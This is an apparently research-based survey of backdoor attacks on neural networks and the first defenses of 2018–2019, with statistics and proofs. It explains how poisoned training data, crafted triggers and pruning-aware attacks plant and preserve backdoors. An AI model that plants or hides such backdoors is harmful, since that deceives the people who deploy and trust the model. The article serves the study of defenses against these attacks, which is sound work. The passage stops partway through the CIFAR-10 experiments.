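# The first backdoor defenses, 2018–2019: what they assumed about the defender and the trigger, and how later attacks tested those assumptions

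## Outsourced training and the first backdoor attacks, 2017

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Without the trigger the network works normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. A face recognition system with a backdoor might normally identify every employee correctly but mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses for the chief executive. Several research groups showed in 2017 how to plant such behavior, and the first widely used defenses followed between May 2018 and May 2019. Fine-pruning removes idle parts of a network and retrains the rest. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are designed to find suspicious training examples, and Neural Cleanse is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model.

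Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse are meant for someone who has received a suspect model and holds a small set of trustworthy examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are meant for someone who trains the model herself, on data that may include an attacker's examples. This difference goes back to the attacks of 2017, which did not all target the same kind of victim.

### How a classifier learns a backdoor

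An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign", and outputs the most probable class. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, often one that turns negative values into zero. For layer *i*, aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where *a* contains the neurons' outputs, called activations, and the weights *w* and constants *b* are set during training. A neuron is dormant when its activation is zero. The vector of activations that an image produces in a late hidden layer is its latent representation, roughly a summary of the image that the remaining layers use to classify it.

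Training means adjusting the weights to bring the network's answers on labeled examples as close as possible to the labels. This procedure does not check where the examples came from. If the training set contains stop signs with a yellow square on them and the label "speed limit", the network can reduce its error by learning to associate the square with that label. A training set in which an attacker has inserted or altered examples is called a poisoned training set. Fine-tuning is training that starts from existing weights instead of random ones. It usually changes the weights in smaller steps and takes far less time, and it lets people adapt a model to a related task.

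Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants, usually as one chosen class, called the target label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images whose true class is the target label from the attack success rate, because a correct model would classify them that way even without a trigger. The attacker needs a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because nobody deploys a model that fails on ordinary images.

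Guo and colleagues date the earliest demonstrations to 2017. The idea is probably somewhat older, since *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 article by A. Geigel titled "Neural network trojan".

### BadNets: the attacker runs the training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attacker the strongest position, that of an outside trainer who receives the user's dataset and a description of the network and sends back the weights. Because the user fixes the architecture, a malicious trainer cannot add a second network that detects the trigger. The trainer has to build the detection into the weights of the network the user specified. Gu and colleagues did this by adding copies of training images, with the trigger and a false label, to the training set.

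BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, where the trigger could be a single bright pixel in one corner. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor.

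In a more serious test on traffic signs, the trigger was the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), and the networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The yellow-square network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office, on which they had stuck a Post-it. Average clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point with the yellow square and not at all with the flower. With the bomb, it fell by almost three points, and accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

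Two findings in the paper later mattered for defenders. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan an image for local features) that became active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning builds on this observation. They also found that the backdoor survived in weakened form after they retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model would. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

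### The Trojaning Attack: a trigger made to fit the model

People who publish models often keep the training data to themselves. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018; first released as a Purdue technical report in 2017) showed that an attacker can succeed without that data. The attacker downloads a finished model, alters it and publishes the altered version.

Here the attacker chooses the trigger's shape, such as a logo, and computes its colors from the model so that a few selected neurons respond to it strongly. The attacker then retrains the model to associate those neurons with the target label, replacing the missing training data with synthetic inputs that are also computed from the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues had tried arbitrary logos and found that they slightly affect many neurons, which makes it hard to add a new behavior without damaging the old ones.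 The choice of neuron also mattered. In one comparison on face recognition, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of stamped images from the original dataset when it used the neuron their method selected, and on 47.4% when it used a randomly chosen one.

With a trigger covering 7% of the image, the altered face recognition model identified 95.5% of stamped images from the original dataset as the target person, and all of those from an outside dataset. Its accuracy on unstamped images fell by 2.6 points. The attack also worked on models that recognize speech, estimate age and classify the tone of sentences, and it made a simulated car drive off the road when a certain billboard came into view.

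### Data poisoning, and triggers as large as the image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker who does not tamper with the model directly. She secretly adds a few examples to the data the victim collects, and knows neither the model's architecture nor the rest of the training set. Their motivating example is an insider on a company's data collection team.

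The attacks needed very few poisoned examples. The training data came from a face dataset of around 600,000 images. Adding 57 images of faces with a particular pair of glasses gave an attack success rate of around 90%, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as without poisoning (97.83%). To make the network misidentify a single photograph and slightly noisy versions of it, five examples were enough for complete success in all ten trials. A prediction counted only when the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a fairly strict criterion.

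Chen and colleagues also tested triggers that cover the whole image. They blended a cartoon or random noise into every pixel as a weighted average, αk + (1 − α)x, where *k* is the trigger, *x* the original image and α the strength of the blend. With 115 poisoned examples containing random noise at a strength of 0.2, which is hard to see, the attack succeeded on 97.43% of test images that carried the noise at a strength of 0.5, but only 53.74% of those that carried it at 0.2. Clean accuracy was practically unchanged.

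By December 2017, Chen and colleagues had published a working trigger made of noise blended across the whole image. This was five months before fine-pruning and almost a year and a half before Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers. There were two reasons to treat whole-image triggers as a side case, though neither ruled them out. Chen and colleagues thought their practical use was limited because an attacker standing in front of a camera cannot repaint the entire scene, but this does not apply to someone who submits an image file. Liu, Ma and colleagues had tried a watermark spread across the image and got 59.1% success on the original dataset, compared with 95.5% for a compact logo. They blamed layers that keep only the strongest signal in each region, which tend to discard a thinly spread pattern, but their result concerns only one way of building a trigger.

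The same paper tested some obvious remedies for a victim who holds the poisoned data. Counting the examples per label did not help, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a network with 37 layers already trained on clean faces, and training only the last layer on the poisoned data, made some triggers harder to plant and others easier. With the random noise as the trigger, 11 examples now gave an attack success rate of 99.86%.

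### Why the first defender was the person who received the model

Training a large network in 2017 could take weeks on many graphics processors, and few individuals or companies had that much hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented it out. Gu and colleagues noted that two days before the deadline for a major machine learning conference that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. Users could instead download a public model and fine-tune it, often in a few hours on a single processor.

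In both cases the user gets a finished set of weights from a stranger. Weights are very large tables of numbers, so she has to judge the model by measuring its performance. In the BadNets scenario she keeps back a set of labeled examples that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed threshold. This check works against a lazy trainer but is nearly useless against a backdoor, because the held-out examples do not contain the trigger. If the test set is public, a backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one. By including a public dataset in the retraining, Liu, Ma and colleagues produced a backdoored version of VGG16, a popular image classifier, that scored 2.7 points higher on that dataset than the original.

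The obvious person to help was therefore the model recipient, a defender who gets a trained model and did not control its training. She has little computing power, a model she cannot interpret, and a modest clean dataset of correctly labeled, trigger-free examples that she trusts. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse both assume a defender in this position. The victim in Chen and colleagues' attack is instead a data collector, who trains the model herself on data from sources she cannot trust.

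| Defender | Sees the weights? | Sees the training data? | Has clean data? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a training service | Yes, on delivery | Her own dataset, without whatever the service added | Yes, a held-out set | The whole training run, but neither the architecture nor the held-out set |
| Downloader of a public model | Yes | At best a public dataset that the publisher names | Usually a public test set or examples of her own | Everything up to the download |
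| Data collector | Yes, she trains them | All of it, poisoned examples included | Not necessarily | Some examples and sometimes their labels, but not the training |

The first two rows follow the later journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues), which separates the customer from the downloader. The customer still owns the dataset she sent away, so in principle she could train the network herself, though she hired someone to avoid that cost. The downloader may not have that option. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) points out that a user who has only the infected model and some validation data cannot retrain from scratch and has to repair the model. The "Yes" in the weights column slightly overstates the buyer's access, because some sellers lock their models and let the buyer see only inputs and outputs.

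Defenders further down the table have more control over training but can have less clean data. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, ranks the defender as strongest when only the dataset comes from outside and weakest when the whole model does. That ranking is right about control over training, but a defender who collects outside data holds every poisoned example and may have no example that she knows to be clean. Researchers still disagree about what to assume she has. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the defender full control of training and no additional samples, whereas *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, assumes a clean holdout set under every threat model.

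Early defense papers blurred the distinction between a malicious training service and a data poisoner. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced versions of all three 2017 attacks, including the sunglasses attack of Chen and colleagues, and treated each as the work of a malicious training service. This is reasonable for testing a defense, since such a service can do anything a data poisoner can. But a good result against the sunglasses attack only shows how someone who receives a trained model would fare. A data collector without clean examples could not have run the defense.

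### The mitigations in *Neural Trojans*

Liu, Xie and Srivastava had already proposed defenses for the recipient in *Neural Trojans* (2017). They considered a company that buys a trained network from a dishonest vendor. Their network classified handwritten MNIST digits, and its trigger was a different kind of image, a "4" in a printed computer font. Before any defense was applied, the network gave 99.2% of the printed fours the vendor's chosen label.

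"Neural Trojans" describes three defenses. The first screens inputs with decision trees trained on handwritten digits. It caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate images, too many for most products. The second retrains the network on clean digits, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The third passes each input through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images but rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. This disabled 90.2% of the triggers, lowered accuracy by 2.36 points on average, and needed no access to the classifier's weights.

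These defenses require a lot of trusted data. Retraining used up to 12,000 labeled digits. The screening and the autoencoder each used 60,000, as many legitimate examples as the vendor had used to train the network. A buyer with that much labeled data and a task as small as MNIST could train her own network. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg raised another objection, that success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defense would work on real computer vision tasks. Retraining on clean data was still a promising idea, but nobody had shown that it worked on a larger network with a clean dataset that a customer could plausibly own.

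## Fine-pruning: removing unused neurons and retraining, May 2018

Fine-pruning adds a pruning step before the retraining used in "Neural Trojans". The user first deletes neurons that stay inactive on her clean data, on the theory that they contain the backdoor, and then retrains the remaining network. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues tested this on networks for face, speech and traffic-sign recognition. They also designed an attack against pruning, and combined pruning with retraining to counter it.

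### What the user holds and what the trainer may do

Fine-pruning uses the outsourcing scenario from BadNets. The user sends her dataset and the network's architecture to a training service, gets weights back, and deploys them only if they perform well enough on a validation set the service never sees.

In between, the service can do nearly anything except change the architecture. It can add any number of poisoned examples, alter clean ones, change the learning rate or the length of training, or even set the weights by hand. Liu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker because a defense has to withstand one.

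Each step of the defense relies on something the user has in this scenario. She has the weights, so she can measure and delete individual neurons. She can use her validation set to see which neurons are idle and when she has deleted too many. Retraining takes labeled examples without triggers and enough hardware for a short training run. This user should have plenty of examples, since she still owns the dataset she sent away, but someone who downloads a public model may have far fewer. That person especially needs to know how many clean examples retraining takes, but Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the set they used.

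The defense assumes almost nothing about the trigger. The trigger can be small or large, and the attacker can have one target label or several. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, noted that fine-pruning was the only defense they reviewed that did not require every triggered input to go to the same label. (Garg also co-wrote *Fine-Pruning*.) However, the user learns nothing about the attack, not even whether the model had a backdoor, and since she has no triggered inputs, she cannot check whether the defense worked.

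### Pruning by average activation

A network that learns a backdoor and stays accurate on clean inputs must have had spare capacity. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their face and speech networks. If the backdoor occupies neurons that clean inputs never use, deleting those neurons should disable it without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

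The user runs her validation set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is a whole output channel, one feature detector that the network applies across the image.) She deletes the neuron with the lowest average, measures accuracy again, and repeats this until accuracy falls below a limit she chose beforehand. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features sparsely, so deletions there affect the network's behavior more.

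Pruning has roughly three phases. At first the user deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. Then she deletes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally she starts deleting neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and stops when clean accuracy drops.

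The defender can measure only clean accuracy, so she can't tell the first two phases apart. She has to keep pruning until accuracy drops and assume that she has removed the backdoor neurons by then. This works only if backdoor neurons are less active on clean inputs than the neurons the model uses to classify those inputs. If they are equally active, accuracy drops before she reaches them.

The three test attacks came from the papers of 2017:

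- The face network had to recognize 1,283 people, and a pair of sunglasses made it identify the wearer as the attacker's chosen person.
- The speech network recognized spoken digits, and a burst of noise made it answer with the next digit up.
- The traffic-sign network had three classes, and a Post-it note made it answer with either of the two wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured success here as the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − A_triggered/A_clean. Any mistake on a triggered sign helps the attacker, which makes the defender's task harder.

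In all three networks, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply after the defender deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. When the defender stopped pruning at an accuracy loss of 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Pruning also takes little compute, because the user only has to run the network, not train it.

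### The pruning-aware attack

A trainer who expects pruning can predict roughly which neurons the user will delete, because an honestly trained network also has idle neurons. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack therefore puts the backdoor in the neurons that clean inputs use. It confines clean and backdoor behavior to the same part of the layer and leaves the other neurons idle, so that the delivered network still has the architecture the user ordered. When the user prunes the network, the idle neurons are deleted first and the backdoor remains.

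In the resulting face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, between 3% and 15% of the neurons were active on both kinds of input. Without any defense, the attack still worked almost as well as before, with its success rate falling from 99% to 90% on traffic signs and staying about the same on faces and speech.

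Pruning now failed. In face recognition, the attack kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%, too low for the model to be useful. In speech recognition, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In traffic sign recognition, the attack success rate stayed high throughout pruning.

In the networks people had examined, ordinary poisoned training had produced backdoor neurons that were idle on clean inputs, but a trainer does not have to preserve that separation. Liu and colleagues mention that a backdoor could instead suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than whether it responds at all.

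### Why retraining should help

Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. Consider a neuron with output a = max(0, z), where z = w·x + b and *x* is the vector of outputs from the layer before. In training, the change to its weights is proportional to the gradient of the loss *L*:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(z) · x

Here φ′(z) is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative. If a neuron is dormant on every clean example, its gradient is always zero, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change its weights. This is true of the neurons in an ordinary backdoor. In a pruning-aware model, though, the backdoor shares its neurons with clean behavior, so fine-tuning does change their weights.

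Combining the steps targets backdoors in both idle and busy neurons, since pruning removes the former and retraining disturbs the latter. Retraining changes the shared weights, but it won't necessarily erase the backdoor. The clean examples contain no trigger, so nothing in the loss penalizes the model for keeping the backdoor. Experiments are needed to determine whether it disappears.

Liu and colleagues ran that experiment with both attacks on all three networks. Each pair of figures in the table is clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in percent.

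| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
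| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it improved accuracy. It reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less on face and speech recognition. On traffic signs about a third of the attack's effect remained, though any misclassification counted as a successful attack in that test.

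In the face recognition tests, pruning alone and fine-tuning alone each removed the ordinary backdoor completely, so those results don't show that both steps are necessary. Fine-tuning should not have removed the backdoor if its neurons were truly dormant on clean images. Either some clean images did activate them, or changes elsewhere in the network outweighed their signal. The best evidence for combining the steps comes from the ordinary speech attack, which still succeeded 43.5% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 13% after pruning alone, but only 2% after both.

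The pruning-aware speech attack is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Liu and colleagues wrote that pruning removes only decoy neurons from such a model and that fine-tuning then removes the backdoor. If so, fine-pruning should have done about as well as fine-tuning alone, but the attack succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and never after fine-pruning. A likely reason is that the defender keeps pruning past the decoys until accuracy suffers, which also removes some working neurons that carry part of the backdoor. Retraining on clean data would then rebuild only the clean behavior. If this is right, fine-pruning may work partly because the defender deliberately damages the network and then repairs it, and not only because she removes idle neurons.

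The whole procedure took little computing time. Fine-tuning converged within minutes on the high-end processors used in the experiments, while training AlexNet, the network used for speech, from scratch can take more than six days. "Fine-Pruning" describes it as surprising that backdoors could be removed automatically. Nobody knows how to make a computer rewrite an ordinary program from scratch without its hidden functions, but a neural network can relearn its task from examples without a programmer.

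### The choice between the two defenses as a game

Liu and colleagues also compared the defenses as moves in a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and whatever she gains the attacker loses. The speech results give this matrix:

| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

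Whichever attack she faces, the defender does better with fine-pruning. The authors concluded that she should always use it.

"Fine-Pruning" also argues that an attacker who expects plain fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack, because retraining does not change the idle neurons it uses. The traffic-sign results support this. Under fine-tuning, the defender's utility (clean accuracy minus attack success rate) is −0.064 against the ordinary attack (0.857 − 0.921) and 0.453 against the pruning-aware attack. The speech results instead favor the pruning-aware attack, which holds the defender's utility to 0.468, compared with 0.555 for the ordinary attack. For face recognition, the choice of attack or defense makes almost no difference.

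The bigger limitation is that the matrix includes only two attacks, one that predates the defense and one that targets pruning alone. It leaves out an attacker who knows that the user will prune and then retrain, so it cannot show that fine-pruning is the best choice against that attacker.

### How often backdoor neurons are idle

The evidence for idle backdoor neurons came from a handful of networks, each of which the researchers had trained themselves with one set of training choices. Veldanda and Garg went back to the face network with the sunglasses trigger and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the starting weights and similar settings. They found versions in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons, and fine-pruning failed on them. This is more worrying than the pruning-aware attack, because a trainer could produce such a network by accident. (In the same paper's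 side-by-side test of nine attacks, fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 20% for only one.)

Wang and colleagues, the Neural Cleanse group, reported a different failure. When they applied fine-pruning to a network that recognizes 43 kinds of German traffic sign, its performance dropped rapidly. They mention this in one sentence, without figures, and do not say there whether they then retrained the network, the step meant to restore accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with what they saw when testing their own pruning method on a face recognition network. That network's second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, and those for clean and triggered inputs were "heavily mixed". Pruning that layer lowered accuracy by 16 points, while pruning the last convolutional layer, which Liu and colleagues had chosen, worked much better.

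In a larger comparison, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, 2025) tested fine-pruning against 12 existing attacks on ResNet18, a common image classifier, using 5% of the training data as the clean dataset. The attack success rate stayed above 60% for seven of the attacks, including BadNets with its simple patch (71.7%) and the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues (99.99%). Fine-pruning nearly eliminated four others, including WaNet (4.6%), a later attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, so an attack that is harder for a person to see is evidently not always harder to prune.

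The original premise was that a small number of neurons carry the backdoor and that clean inputs leave those neurons idle. The results of Xu and colleagues favor the first claim over the second. They measured how much the trigger changed the output of each of 512 neurons, and in the backdoored networks a few neurons reacted far more strongly than the rest. But low average activation on clean inputs was a poor way to find the backdoor neurons. A pruning method that instead selects neurons whose weights are unusually sensitive to disturbance cut BadNets to 1.1% and the blended trigger to 0.3%, using only 1% of the training data.

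The same experiments cast doubt on the ranking in the utility matrix. Plain fine-tuning left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning against nine of the 12 attacks, even though it had a fifth as much clean data. Against BadNets, the rate was 44.0% after fine-tuning and 71.7% after fine-pruning. Fine-tuning usually reduced clean accuracy somewhat more, and the two methods may have differed in how heavily they retrained the network. The results therefore don't prove that pruning is harmful, but they make it hard to argue that the defender should always prune first.

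Liu and colleagues had also allowed for a trainer who sets weights by hand, but they did not test this attack. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested it in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and their attacks still succeeded at least 81% of the time after fine-pruning. However, ordinary poisoned models in the same experiment also kept success rates between 69% and 98%.

### A starting point that the attacker chooses

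Liu and colleagues acknowledged that retraining could not guarantee the backdoor's removal. Fine-tuning starts from the weights the attacker supplied and adjusts them to reduce error on clean data until it reaches a local minimum. A network with a backdoor can have the same low error on clean data as one without. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive therefore has to supply weights close to a minimum where it is still present, and fine-tuning will settle there.

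Liu and colleagues could not rule out that such weights exist. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, because at the extreme the network would be training from random weights again. But the user would then have to do the full training run that she had outsourced. They left open how much noise would be enough.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) confirmed the worry in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They showed that fine-tuning readily moves an ordinary backdoored model's parameters out of the region where its backdoor works, but that a trainer can prepare a model whose parameters stay inside it.

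Fine-tuning does not always remove even ordinary backdoors. Liu and colleagues had removed their face backdoor completely by fine-tuning until the network stopped improving. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture and a dataset of the same 1,283 people, with a white square as the trigger, but retrained for only one pass over a clean 10% of the training data. The attack still succeeded on 95.1% of images. The triggers differed as well as the amount of retraining, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it shows that the claim "fine-tuning removes the backdoor" means little without the number of examples and the length of training.

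### Networks of other kinds, and tests of half the defense

All three networks in "Fine-Pruning" were convolutional and used neurons that turn negative values into zero. The definition of a dormant neuron and the argument about zero gradients both depend on that type of neuron. "Fine-Pruning" warned that the defense might not work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing.

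Later results outside this family are mixed. *CatBack* (2025) attacked two transformer networks that classify rows of tables. Fine-pruning deleted up to 90% of the neurons in certain layers and retrained the networks for five passes over the data. In one network, accuracy recovered, but so did most of the attack's effectiveness. In the other, fine-pruning removed the backdoor on smaller datasets with two classes but failed on a large dataset and on one with many classes. *CatBack* suggests that more neurons help represent complicated data, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

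Some reported failures of fine-pruning concern only the pruning step. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) presents an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class each time the backdoor is used. It calls fine-pruning ineffective based on a plot of accuracy and attack success against the number of neurons removed, but its description of the test doesn't mention retraining. Liu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can defeat pruning alone, so a result like this adds little to what is known about pruning combined with retraining.

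*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) states that it tested only the pruning stage. Its attack targets spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, and uses poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. Pruning that reduced accuracy by up to four points left the attack mostly intact, which *Temporal Poisoning* attributes to neurons that serve both the backdoor and the normal task. It predicts that retraining would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results give reason to doubt this untested prediction, because the pruning-aware models also had shared neurons, and fine-pruning reduced their attack success rate to zero on two of three tasks.

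Fine-pruning was still a standard baseline in October 2026, when Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, applied it to models that answer questions about images. Their defender has the suspect weights and a small clean dataset, much like the user of 2018, but she also has the public weights from which the untrusted party started, so she can compute exactly what that party changed. Yang and colleagues found that a few directions within this change carry the backdoor, and that removing them reduced the attack success rate to about zero. Fine-pruning and three other baseline defenses left in place at least 93% of the change's energy (its squared size) along those directions.

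## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: defenders who hold the training data, November 2018

Fine-pruning was designed for defenders who receive a trained network. In November 2018, two groups published methods for defenders who collect the data and train the network themselves. Both methods use the backdoored network's latent representations to find the examples that planted the backdoor. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) ranks the examples in each class by their distance from the class average along one direction and removes the most extreme. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits each class into two clusters and tests whether either is poisoned. (Bryant Chen, the first author, worked at IBM and is not the Chen of the 2017 data-poisoning attack.)

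### An attacker who supplies data but does not train

Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but "does not train the model". The user trains it on data from an outside source. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some fraction of the examples and their labels, but "cannot manipulate the training process or final model". They had in mind malicious data curators and crowdsourcing workers, and any other compromised source of data.

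This attacker is weaker than the training service that fine-pruning was meant to resist, because she can influence the weights only through her examples, which the victim keeps. The defender also doesn't need a clean dataset. Chen and colleagues presented their method as the first to detect backdoor poisoning without any trusted data, and objected that fine-pruning needs a trusted set that is expensive to verify. Tran and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use trusted data either.

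These two defenses therefore should not be grouped with fine-pruning, which is a tool for someone who has a suspect model and a few clean examples. The papers' own wording may have encouraged that grouping. Tran and colleagues describe their threat model as "related to" that of BadNets, where the main attacker was a malicious training service. They adopted the BadNets method of poisoning a dataset, but not its assumption about who runs the training. The abstract by Chen and colleagues lists "users of pre-trained model from a catalog" among the people who cannot be sure that their systems are safe. But their algorithm begins by training a network on the suspect data, which a catalog user normally doesn't have.

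### Spectral signatures: scoring examples along one direction

The user first trains a network on all of her data, including any poisoned examples. She will throw this network away later, and for now needs only its latent representations. Let R(x) be the representation of example *x*. For each class, she takes the *n* examples with that label and does the following:

1. She computes their average representation, R̂ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ), and subtracts it from each of them.
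2. She stacks the centered vectors as the rows of a matrix and computes its top right singular vector *v*, the direction along which the vectors vary most.
3. She gives each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. She removes the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

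She then trains a new network from random weights on the remaining data.

If an attacker adds images of planes with a trigger to the class "bird", that class contains a large group of real birds and a small group of planes. The network is trained to label both groups as birds, and the trigger is the best evidence for that label in the plane images. Tran and colleagues reasoned that training therefore amplifies the trigger's signal through the layers, until the planes form a separate group in the latent representations. The difference between the two groups then dominates the variation within the class, and *v* points roughly from one group to the other. They called this a spectral signature because it appears in the spectrum of the covariance matrix.

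Simpler measurements did not separate poisoned images from clean ones. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary photographs of one class vary too much. In the latent representations, the vectors for clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially in length, and projecting them onto a random direction did not separate them either.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved when such a calculation succeeds, adapting results from robust statistics, which studies estimation from partly corrupted data. In their lemma, ε is the poisoned share of the class, not a count, and has to be below one half. Clean representations have mean μ_D and poisoned ones μ_W, and within each group the variance in every direction is at most σ². The top direction separates the groups if

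‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

"Separates" means that there is a cutoff distance from the overall mean, measured along *v*, that puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side.

The proof looks at where the variance of the mixed class comes from. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. Along a unit vector *u*, the variance is

(1 − ε) · (clean variance) + ε · (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)².

The first two terms add up to at most σ² in any direction. The third comes from the gap between the means and equals ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line connecting them. Under the lemma's condition this is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than 3σ² because ε is below one half. The third term is zero perpendicular to that line, so the variance there is at most σ², and the top direction must point largely along the line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then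 bounds the number of examples on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The poisoned share is 500/5,500, or 1/11, so the squared distance between the means must be at least 66σ², or a distance of about 8.1σ. With 250 poisoned images among 5,250, the share is 1/21 and the required distance rises to about 11.2σ. A smaller group contributes less variance, so it must lie farther away to determine the top direction.

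In the example with 500 images, suppose *v* points exactly from one mean to the other. The clean group is ten times larger, so the overall mean is 0.7σ from the clean mean and 7.4σ from the poisoned mean. A cutoff halfway between these distances, at about 4.1σ, is 3.3σ from either group's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 9.1% of each group can be that far from its mean. If the representations followed a bell curve, the share would be below 0.1%.

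The lemma concerns idealized distributions, and the version for finite samples has stricter conditions. It replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the required distances to about 10.5σ and 14.5σ. It also requires on the order of (d log n)/ε examples, where *d* is the number of values in a representation. Representations in networks of the kind Tran and colleagues used have 4,096 values. With 500 poisoned images, d/ε alone is about 45,000, far more than the 5,500 images in the class. The theory explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that it works on a dataset of this size.

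### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. They chose eight pairs of a source class and a target label, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they generated triggers shaped like a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random position and color. They added the trigger to 250 or 500 source-class images and put these in the training set under the target label, adding 5% or 10% to the target class. They took the representations from a late layer of a residual network, a common type of image classifier.

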